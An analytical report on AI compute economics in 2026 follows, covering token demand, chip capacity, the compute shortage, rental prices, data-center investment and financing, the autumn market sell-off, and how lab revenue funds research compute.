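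Demand would respond much more to lower prices if AI could do the reviewing. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses this possibility in connection with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI named after Jevons and designed to make cheap, quick decisions inside other software. A company that now checks a tenth of its transactions could check them all. It could also judge a proposal against 20 criteria instead of three, or use one AI model to review another's checks.

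Hill treats this as a hypothesis and lists several ways it could fail. A company may have little need for more checks, or may not trust the results. People still have to choose the criteria, gather the evidence and handle the exceptions, which could cost far more than the model. They also have to decide whether the results justify acting.

Adding more AI reviewers also has sharply diminishing returns, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study in which nine frontier models were equivalent to only about two independent judges. If every pair of models is equally likely to share an error, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.3. Running a test or consulting a different source of evidence would help more than asking a tenth model.

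### Do agents work at weekends?

If agents mostly worked without people, businesses' AI use would be spread more evenly through the week than their employees' work. Perfectly even use would put 14.3% of weekly tokens on Sunday. In the Ramp data that Kharazian and Stevens examined, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5% share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

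The low level of weekend usage relative to weekdays is good evidence that agents working around the clock don't account for most of these businesses' usage. The decline in that level is harder to interpret. If use led by people followed the same weekly pattern as card spending, and autonomous agents used the same number of tokens every day, the agents' share of tokens would have fallen from 42% in late 2025 to zero by the summer of 2026. That is hard to believe when agents were improving and spreading. A change in the mix of users is a more likely explanation. The early heavy users may have included many developers who worked at weekends, with ordinary office staff joining later.

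Agents may also have done more on Sundays even though Sunday's share fell. If total token use grew fivefold over the period, Sunday use more than tripled.

The test could also miss autonomous work that happens on weekdays. One commenter on Kharazian and Stevens's article pointed out that customers send most of their support requests during the week, so an agent that handled every request alone would still be busiest then. Another said AT&T starts all its agents under human oversight and gives them more autonomy only once their accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90s. If other companies do the same, unsupervised use could lag well behind the number of agents.

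The day of the week also doesn't show how much work each person starts. Someone who starts ten agents on Monday morning and checks the results that evening adds only to weekday use. Ramp's data leave out AI developers' own research, where large teams of agents may already work through the weekend. A better test would record who started each run, how long it lasted and whether anyone reviewed the result before the company acted on it.

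If people do start and review most tasks, their working hours still limit usage, but that limit is much higher than the one set by their reading speed. Suppose an employee starts 20 requests a day like the one with four agents and spends 15 minutes reviewing each result, or five hours in total. The agents use 42 million tokens a day, about 1,900 times as many as the employee could read in an hour. With caching, this costs about $480 a month, compared with $16.32 per employee at the median company that pays for AI and $801 in the top 10%. The employee has little time to review more, so if token prices fell tenfold, the bill would drop to about $48 unless each request used more tokens or AI took over some of the reviewing.

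## Is AI usage limited by demand or by supply?

AI usage can also stop growing because providers run out of chips. Customers then want more AI than they can get, so usage is a poor guide to where demand would stop growing.

Suppose customers want 100 billion tokens a day at the current price, but providers can supply only 70 billion. If demand grows to 150 billion, usage stays at 70 billion and looks saturated. If providers then add 20% more capacity and happen to cut prices by 10%, usage rises to 84 billion. An analyst who compared the two changes would calculate a price elasticity of 1.7, even though the price cut had no effect on usage.

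### How many tokens can the chips produce?

In May 2026, Epoch AI used a model of how AI servers work to estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had the capacity to produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the input at once and store intermediate results that the model will need when it refers back to the text. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, so the chips' computing speed sets the limit. In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the stored results from memory again, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves from memory to the processors.

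Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in the estimate, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips, one of the two Blackwell types in the estimate, can read all the parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds. One reading serves every customer whose answer the rack is generating, so large batches take much less time per customer. At the chips' rated speeds, with 8,000 input tokens per request, reading the memory takes 0.92 seconds for a batch of 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and 1.3 seconds for a batch of 870. Beyond about 870 customers, computing speed becomes the limit and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000 input tokens per request, that point comes at about 130 customers.

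The model includes two techniques that providers use to get more output from a rack. They can process the next customers' input while the processors would otherwise be waiting for memory. They can also have a small AI model predict the next few tokens and a large AI model check those predictions together, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

In theory, a rack could then produce a little over 600,000 output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens. Real servers lose time coordinating chips and moving data between them, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lower the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. The benchmark runs with the highest output used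 much smaller systems than a full rack, so the adjusted estimate is still an extrapolation.

### Is demand growing faster than capacity?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a given model and length of request. Two rough measures of demand, Google's token count and the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers, have been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand roughly triples each year relative to capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a sign that a "compute crunch" is near or already here, but attributes the views in the analysis to Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, not to the organization.

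The levels of token use and chip capacity are harder to reconcile with a shortage than their growth rates are. Exponential View's estimate puts the world's token use at about 5 billion a second in early 2026, counting input and output. Counted the same way, the Blackwell chips could process about 180 billion tokens a second with short requests and 65 billion with long ones. The world would have been using 3% to 8% of that capacity, and filling it would take two to three more years.

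The most important caveat is that nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Emberson and Sevilla guess that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger, even allowing for OpenAI's higher profit margin. Developers also need chips for research and development. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, cites reports that this work took about 60% of their compute.

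If the average model needed four times as much compute as Kimi K2.6 and 60% of the chips were used for research, a load of 8% would become 80%. But the Blackwell chips in the estimate make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and including the rest lowers the load to about 32%. There must also be enough capacity for the busiest hours, and some of the chips may not have been running yet. In a spring 2026 blog post, Alderson reported hearing that liquid cooling problems had put the installation of GB200 chips far behind schedule. Capacity also varied between companies. Heim said that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, so one company could run short while the world as a whole did not.

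The need for chips may also have grown less than the tenfold growth in tokens suggests. If the compute needed for an average token falls by two thirds in a year, because customers choose smaller models or reuse more cached input, capacity growing 3.4-fold can serve ten times as many tokens. Better software also reduces the compute needed per token, though it can create demand by making new uses affordable.

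Emberson and Sevilla also estimate that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as those at the largest technology companies, together they would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce with long requests, but it assumes that all these engineers would use the full $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some of its own. The lower figure is based on average use at Meta, which tokenmaxxing may have inflated.

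Chip supply has kept growing since then, but more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Google's own chips also add to supply. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second quarter. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful.

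Even a 4.6-fold increase is small compared with Goldman Sachs's estimate that token demand rose about 18-fold between December 2025 and September 2026. Providers could serve that much growth only if they had spare capacity or if the average compute per token fell sharply.

### Rationing

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude began to reach their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-fee subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks, according to Scientific American. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding tool Codex was surging. Many people thought OpenAI was doing this to free up chips, and Alderson considered this likely.

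Flat fees explain part of the rationing, because they give a company a reason to limit its heaviest users even if it has plenty of chips. But Anthropic's stricter limits applied at peak hours, which suggests it lacked capacity. Its service was also unreliable that spring. When it tightened its limits, some customers moved to rivals, which increased the load on the rivals' servers.

Economists would expect a company in this position to raise its prices. Heim thought AI companies preferred to ration so that everyone got some access, and expected prices to rise eventually. Gaining market share was another reason to hold prices down. Customers would have wanted fewer tokens at a higher price, so the amount of unmet demand depended partly on the companies' pricing.

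New capacity was slow to arrive because chips, memory, gas turbines and skilled workers were all scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract prices for some kinds of memory reached about four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some companies delayed or abandoned plans to install AI servers, which made the shortage worse.

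Cloud companies were still reporting shortages that summer. Tunguz quotes Sundar Pichai of Alphabet saying in July that the company was "supply constrained". Andy Jassy of Amazon expected customers' demand to exceed the company's capacity in both 2026 and 2027. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said in May that cloud companies' chips were "sold out". All three had an interest in reporting shortages, because their companies sell chips or computing and want shareholders to support further expansion.

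### What happened to chip rents?

Rents are better evidence of scarcity because customers pay them. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. But Tunguz, citing Silicon Data, reports that specialized cloud companies' rents for Nvidia chips from the two generations before Blackwell rose 48% in the year to November 2026. CoreWeave, one of the largest of these companies, charged 30% to 50% more when customers renewed their leases.

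In November, the direction of chip rents became less clear. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that rents are still rising, but *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) collects evidence of a decline. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, and the H100 and H200 are from the generation before.

| Measure | Chip | Change in rent |
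|---|---|---|
| Specialized cloud companies, November against October | A100 | up 4.4% |
| | H100 | up 6.7% |
| | B200 | up 10.9% |
| Ornn's index of completed deals, late November against recent peak | B300 | down 24% |
| | H200 | down 16% |
| | B200 | down 9% |
| SpaceX's asking price for small clusters | Blackwell | down 20% to 35% |

The two B200 figures can both be right. If rents rose through October, peaked in early November and then fell slightly, November's average could still be higher than October's. The sources also measure different things. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of completed deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Changes within one index are therefore more reliable than comparisons between indexes.

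SpaceX, which rents out chips in its data centers, cut its price for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10-12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so the cut removed the premium small customers had paid when chips were scarce. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

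Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of falling demand. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so it may be replacing old chips with newer ones. But other renters seem to have more chips than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups are quietly trying to pass on servers they rented. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

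Much of the decline seems to come from supply. A new US rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad, and SemiAnalysis expects sellers to redirect some of those chips to the US. Renters can also expect more supply. In June, JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX has a particular reason to cut its prices early, because its customers can leave on 90 days' notice.

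### Why did token prices fall while chip rents rose?

Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%. This looks contradictory, since renting chips is the main cost of producing tokens. But the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces:

cost per million output tokens = rent for the rack per hour ÷ millions of output tokens it produces per hour

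At $7.50 per chip-hour, a rack of 72 chips costs $540 an hour. At Epoch AI's rate of 400,000 tokens a second, it could produce 1,440 million output tokens in that hour. If customers use only 40% of its capacity, it produces 576 million, at a cost of 94 cents per million. This includes the cost of processing eight input tokens for each output token.

In the table below, rents rise 48%, the provider then fills more of its capacity, and finally it switches to a model that needs half as much compute. Apart from Epoch AI's production rate and the 48% rise, the figures are invented.

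| | Rent per chip-hour | Output tokens a second at full load | Capacity used | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $7.50 | 400,000 | 40% | $0.94 |
| Rent rises 48% | $11.10 | 400,000 | 40% | $1.39 |
| Servers are also fuller | $11.10 | 400,000 | 60% | $0.93 |
| The model also needs half the compute | $11.10 | 800,000 | 60% | $0.46 |

The cost per token falls by half despite the higher rent. If a chip produces three times as many tokens, it can earn more per hour even when each token sells for half as much, so an AI company might agree to pay the higher rent.

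For Anthropic's figures to fit this explanation exactly, each chip would have had to produce 2.9 times as many paid tokens in November as in August. Better software could hardly have achieved that in three months. Greater use of cached tokens makes such an increase much easier, because chips do little work to process them. Customers switching to cheaper models had a similar effect.

Rents also take time to affect costs. A rent index measures the price of new leases, but AI companies get many of their chips under older contracts and pay more only when they renew them. Until then, token prices can fall while rents rise, even if efficiency doesn't improve. Companies can also accept lower profits. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute.

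Parekh cites higher rents and cheaper tokens together as short-term evidence for the Jevons paradox. They do show that demand for chips was growing faster than supply until about early November. But only extra demand caused by cheaper tokens would count as a Jevons effect, and customers might have wanted more chips because models had improved, developers were doing more research, or chips elsewhere had arrived late.

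### Shortage, saturation or glut?

In a shortage, customers want more AI at current prices than the chips can supply. Under saturation, lower prices no longer lead customers to use much more. In a glut, usage is still growing, but companies have added chips even faster, as telecom companies did with fiber around 2000. Saturation and a glut both lower chip rental prices and leave servers idle, so telling them apart requires usage data.

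| | Shortage | Saturation | Glut | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Rise, even for old chips | Fall | Fall | Higher than a year ago, but falling in November on some measures |
| Price of the same model's tokens | Steady or rising | Falls | Falls toward the cost of running the chips | Several large cuts |
| Number of tokens | Grows only as fast as capacity allows | Levels off despite lower prices | Keeps growing | Growing very fast |
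| Share of capacity in use | High, with limits at busy hours | Falls | Falls | Unknown, but some servers are unsold or up for sublet |

Token prices are the least reliable of the four signs. They can fall even in a shortage if providers learn to produce tokens with less compute, and the average price also falls when customers use more cached tokens or cheaper models. Tunguz notes that in July 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 5, and less than a week later OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Frontier models can be scarce while small ones are plentiful. Emberson and Sevilla expected a crunch to have roughly this effect, with large models reserved for the most valuable work and everyday users moving to small ones.

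Token counts on Ramp and OpenRouter were still rising fast in the fall, which is strong evidence that usage had not saturated. Spending grew far more slowly, so it could have been saturating even as usage rose. Token counts also don't measure how much more work the chips did, because many of the added tokens were probably cached.

Data on utilization, the share of capacity in use, would largely settle whether demand or supply limits AI usage, but AI companies don't publish it. Average utilization could look low even during a shortage, because a provider might turn customers away every afternoon while half its chips sit idle overnight. Utilization at the busiest hours would be more informative, excluding chips the company has switched to research for lack of customers.

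Rents are therefore the strongest evidence. For most of 2026, rents, rationing and the cloud companies' statements all pointed to a shortage. Flat usage during that period would have been poor evidence of saturation, though token usage mostly kept growing. The November declines suggest the shortage is easing, but they don't yet amount to a glut. After rising 48% and then falling 16%, rents are still about a quarter higher than they were at the start. In a severe glut, owners would rent out old chips for little more than the cost of running them. An H200 uses roughly 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, while SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour to rent one.

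The supply arriving in 2027 will make it easier to tell whether demand or supply is limiting usage. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction for delivery that year, and suggests that the shortage could move from buildings to chips, in which case rents should recover. If rents instead keep falling while the amount of computing that customers pay for keeps growing quickly, the industry will have built too much too soon. If that growth also slows, even as tokens get cheaper, saturation becomes the more likely explanation.

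## What would each outcome mean for investment in data centers and chips?

Chip sales depend more on how fast demand for computing grows than on how large it already is. Investment in data centers can therefore fall while customers use more AI every year.

### Why investment can fall while demand rises

Economists call this effect the accelerator. Suppose a company needs capacity K in proportion to the demand Y that it serves, so that K = kY, and a share δ of its capacity wears out each year. Its investment for the year is:

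investment = k·ΔY + δK

Here ΔY is the rise in demand and K is capacity at the start of the year. The table uses k = 2 and δ = 0.2.

| Demand | New capacity | Replacements | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 100 to 200 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Rises from 200 to 260 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Stays at 260 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

When demand growth slows from 100% to 30%, investment falls by 17%. Demand would have to grow by 40% to keep investment at 240. If demand then stops growing, investment roughly halves, even though customers are using as much as ever. For AI, k (the dollars of equipment needed per unit of demand) also falls over time, because better chips and software produce more tokens per dollar of equipment. Token use therefore has to grow even faster to keep chip orders level.

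Long construction times make the swings larger because companies have to order capacity before they know what demand will be. Suppose a data center takes two years to build. Demand has just doubled to 200 units, and the company expects it to double twice more by the time the data center opens, so it orders enough capacity for 800. If demand instead grows by 30% a year, it reaches only 338 by then. If that growth continues and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year, the company could go nearly two more years without buying chips.

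### How much revenue does the spending need?

The largest US cloud companies are on track to make capital expenditures of $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Phillips reports. Forecasts have risen quickly. In March, *AI capex cycle*, a report by the German insurer Allianz, put their 2026 spending at about $575 billion. Epoch AI counted $156 billion of actual spending in the first quarter, and Dubach counted $230 billion in the third quarter for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

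Forecasters expect this spending to rise from 1.4% of US economic output in 2025 to 2.4% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, then stay at 3% through 2029, according to Apollo figures cited by Marcuard Family Office, a Swiss wealth manager. Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% of output in 2000, and housing investment peaked at 6.6% in 2005.

Even a leveling off in AI investment would slow economic growth, because investment adds to growth only when it increases. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* projects that AI investment's contribution to US growth will fall from about 1.4 percentage points in 2026–27 to 0.6 in 2030.

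The next table estimates how much revenue data center owners need each year to pay for this equipment. It assumes that:

- 60% of the money buys servers that last five years, and 40% buys buildings and power equipment that last 25 years.
- Owners want a 10% annual return on the money they still have tied up, and recover their costs in equal yearly amounts.
- Each $40 billion buys a gigawatt of capacity, which runs at full power all year on electricity costing 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

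The $5.5 trillion in the last column is a forecast of big US technology companies' cumulative spending by 2030. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the European Central Bank (ECB) cites this forecast.

| Yearly cost (billions) | 2026 spending ($800 billion) | 2026 and 2027 ($1.9 trillion) | Forecast to 2030 ($5.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $109 | $258 | $748 |
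| Return | $53 | $126 | $365 |
| Electricity | $14 | $33 | $96 |
| Total | $176 | $418 | $1,209 |

The totals leave out staff, repairs and taxes, and they depend heavily on how long servers last. If servers last three years instead of five, the equipment bought in 2026 needs $242 billion a year instead of $176 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $131 billion a year at their latest reported rates. If they spent two thirds of it on compute, data center owners would receive $87 billion a year, half the revenue needed to pay for the 2026 equipment. The rest has to come from other AI companies, ordinary cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products, such as search and advertising.

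AI developers would need $1.8 trillion a year in revenue to cover the 2030 total on their own, about 14 times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. Their revenue would have to nearly double every year for four years, or grow by 62% a year if revenue from other uses paid for half the equipment. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than either rate, but OpenAI's revenue was flat in the fall.

### Borrowing for equipment that wears out

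Companies pay for servers when they buy them but spread the cost over several years in their accounts. On the assumptions above, $800 billion of spending adds only $109 billion to the next year's reported costs, so profits can look healthy while cash runs out. Croucher reports that most US hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative this year, even though their earnings have broadly met expectations.

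Hyperscalers have borrowed to fill much of the gap, and other companies have borrowed against hyperscalers' commitments. A hyperscaler might agree to lease a data center that another company will own, and the owner then borrows against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the data center is in use.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture that built it, the full debt stays off Meta's balance sheet.

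The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counts more than $3 trillion at seven. *KI-Boom auf Pump*, by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, puts the figure for large US technology companies at $2.6 trillion. The companies will make these payments over many years, so the totals aren't directly comparable with a year's revenue.

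Some of this debt will outlast the equipment it paid for. Allianz Trade's *The AI boom* (2026) puts the usual length of data center financing at about 15 years. Suppose an owner borrows $100 million for 15 years at 6.58%, the yield on Hyperion's bonds, and repays it in equal yearly payments. It spends $60 million on servers and $40 million on a building. After five years it still owes $77 million, but the servers have worn out and the building is worth about $32 million. The owner then has to borrow more to buy new servers, and lenders will agree only if they expect customers to keep paying.

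### Three outcomes for chip owners

The table below follows three outcomes over one year, using invented numbers. In each, the price per token falls by 60% and compute per token falls by half. Owners start the year with 100 chips, all in use, after buying 60 the year before. Twenty chips wear out during the year. The owners expect the need for compute to double, so they have already ordered 120 more, which brings the total to 200.

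| | Spending keeps rising | Tokens rise, spending is flat | Tokens level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 times as many | 2.5 times as many | Unchanged |
| Token spending | Up 60% | Unchanged | Down 60% |
| New chips actually needed | 120 | 45 | None |
| Share of the 200 chips in use | 100% | 63% | 25% |
| Token spending per chip | Down 20% | Down 50% | Down 80% |

**Spending keeps rising.** Chip orders double and every chip has a customer. Rents stay high enough for most owners to refinance their loans, though an owner who counted on a constant income per chip could still fall short. AI developers can pay for more of their computing out of revenue. Dubach thinks AI revenue can catch up with the investment only if it draws on money now spent on labor.

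Individual AI developers can still fail in a growing market. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month. If a developer has promised to pay for computing and then loses its customers, it bears the loss first, then its investors and the data center's owner. Households may lose too. Croucher cites research finding that data centers raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses.

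**Tokens rise but spending is flat.** Customers get 2.5 times as many tokens for the same money, while owners earn half as much per chip. The next year, another fifth of the chips wear out, leaving owners with 160. If tokens rise 2.5-fold again and compute per token halves again, owners need only 156 chips, so orders fall further, to zero.

Neoclouds, which are specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, would probably lose the most. Allianz Trade considers them the most exposed because they have large debts and depend on high prices. It estimates that a technology giant could absorb a $50 billion loss, while a $5 billion loss might put a neocloud out of business. Lenders would lose money on the neoclouds' debts, and chipmakers would lose orders.

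AI developers' finances would depend on their contracts. A developer that rents chips by the month could benefit from falling rents, but one that has committed to years of payments at old prices would have to cut research or raise more money from investors.

Dubach gives some reasons to take this outcome seriously. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, slightly faster than developers' use of Google's models has grown. But as Dubach acknowledges, customers don't buy tokens at fixed-capability prices, and the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Open-weight models account for 19% of businesses' tokens but only 4% of their spending, so developers of frontier models could keep growing for a while even if total spending stalled.

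**Token use levels off.** Three quarters of the chips sit idle, and the surplus grows each year as software improves. Owners stop ordering chips and compete for customers until rents approach the cost of electricity. Developers' revenue falls along with token prices, so they can pay for new models only with investors' money.

Losses would then spread well beyond neoclouds. Hyperscalers would owe payments on data centers they didn't need, and the ECB warns that the debt behind those contracts would gradually move onto their balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings. Chipmakers would lose orders and investments. Nvidia, for example, owns stakes in some of its customers and has backed their data center loans. Allianz Trade estimates that a burst AI bubble could cut stock market values by up to 30%.

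According to FXStreet (2026), economists at the German bank Commerzbank thought in July that a bust would hurt shareholders much more than banks, because companies had paid for most of the boom with their own cash. That is less reassuring now that debt has grown. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still doesn't consider banks heavily exposed to AI, but warns that losses could reach them through investment funds and other lenders.

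### Why did AI shares fall in autumn 2026?

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite stock index reached a record on October 6. On November 5 it entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak, and the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

Shares of companies that sell or rent out computing equipment fell the most. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9% during the day, AMD 15% and CoreWeave 12%, while Amazon and Alphabet fell 2% to 2.5%. CoreWeave and Nebius had by then lost at least half their value since October 6.

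Investors gave several reasons:

- **Limits on construction.** Voters had backed limits on data centers in the midterm elections two days earlier, and investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow building. Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that pauses could threaten about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028.
- **Expensive borrowing.** Higher interest rates had made it harder for neoclouds to raise money. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave reached a record.
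- **Doubtful returns.** Investors were unsure that AI would earn enough to justify the spending.

Later in the month, the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher attributes this partly to high interest rates and to Anthropic's stock market debut, which tested how much investors would pay for AI companies. Nvidia fell 23% that week, although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. It fell partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The board reinstated him the following Monday.

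Only the doubts about returns directly concern demand for AI. Limits on construction would reduce chip sales but make existing chips scarcer, which should help companies that already own them. CoreWeave owns many chips, yet its shares fell and its debt became more expensive to insure, so investors were probably worried mainly about its ability to borrow. The sell-off is therefore weak evidence that demand is saturating. It could still reduce investment, because a company that can't raise money has to cancel data centers even if customers want them.

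### Is investment outrunning sales?

Allianz researchers found a 46% gap between growth in AI investment and growth in sales, compared with about 32% in the telecom bubble of 2001, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*.

The figures are hard to interpret because 李 doesn't name the Allianz report or explain how Allianz calculated them. They don't appear in the summary of *AI capex cycle* or of an earlier Allianz report, *AI bubble o'clock, Japan's spendy stimulus and EM central banks*. The figures might compare growth rates in a single year or over several years, and "sales" could mean the revenue of AI developers, cloud companies or the whole technology industry.

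Even if the figures are right, a large gap doesn't prove that companies are overbuilding. In the accelerator example, a company with steady demand of 100 invests 40 a year. When demand doubles, its investment rises sixfold to 240, even though it builds only what it needs. Investment rises faster than sales when growth picks up, and the gap becomes a problem only if the expected sales don't arrive.

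*AI capex cycle* describes bubble pressures as moderate and predicts that hyperscalers' investment will hold up, though it notes that lenders have begun to charge technology companies more.

### Cash, contracts and busy servers

People who defend the spending usually point out that hyperscalers have large cash reserves and profitable businesses outside AI, unlike many of the telecom companies that went bankrupt around 2002. Goldman Sachs researchers add that American companies' profit margins have risen during this boom, whereas they shrank in the late 1990s. This is a good reason to expect hyperscalers to survive a downturn, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep investing, since most now spend more cash than they earn and rising margins partly reflect costs that they haven't yet recorded.

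Defenders also cite signed contracts. The Finnish research company Inderes reports that cloud companies' order backlogs grew to nearly $1.5 trillion in early 2026 (it wrote "billion", evidently by mistake). If demand falls short, contracts protect a data center's owner by moving the loss to the customer. When the customer is an AI developer that depends on investors' money, the protection lasts only as long as the developer can pay.

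Some contracts also make demand look stronger than it is. Chipmakers often finance their customers' purchases, so they fund part of their own reported demand. ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that this "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge."

The third defense is that servers are full. The shortages and high chip rents of 2026 show that companies weren't building far ahead of demand at the start of the year. But chips ordered in 2026 will serve demand in 2027 and 2028, so full servers in 2026 don't show that those chips will be needed. Telecom companies also had busy networks when they placed the orders that ruined them.

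Slower spending might make the boom last longer. Croucher reports that Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Treasury Partners, told Reuters that a slowdown would "extend the cycle over a longer time period". A company that waits for demand to arrive before ordering more chips is less likely to end up with idle ones, but it risks losing customers to a rival that ordered earlier. So companies may keep building even when they suspect that the industry is building too much.

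## What would each outcome mean for AI progress and timelines?

Customers' spending affects AI progress mainly by determining how much compute AI labs can afford for research. Revenue pays for some of it directly and helps labs raise the rest of the money from investors and lenders. Labs use their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train new models, and better models bring in more revenue.

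### From revenue to compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to press figures that Epoch AI compiled. That was 1.5 times its revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors had to cover the difference. In the third quarter of 2026 its compute bill was nearly $10 billion, which was less than 60% of its revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares that quarter's annual rate, about $40 billion, with the $433 million spent in 2023. Investors could not have funded a 90-fold increase for long without growth in revenue.

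In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this process a flywheel. Revenue at frontier companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, though growth has slowed since.

Lenders often commit money before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced $50 billion of data center investment in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans for the project. The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest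 on most of the protected debt, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't protect.

Expected demand therefore determines how much research compute a lab will have a year or two later. If lenders came to expect saturation, they could refuse new loans even while customers were still spending more every month. Chips that lenders had already agreed to finance would keep arriving.

### How much compute do labs have?

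Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, with every type of chip converted into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The shares below are fractions of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
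|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

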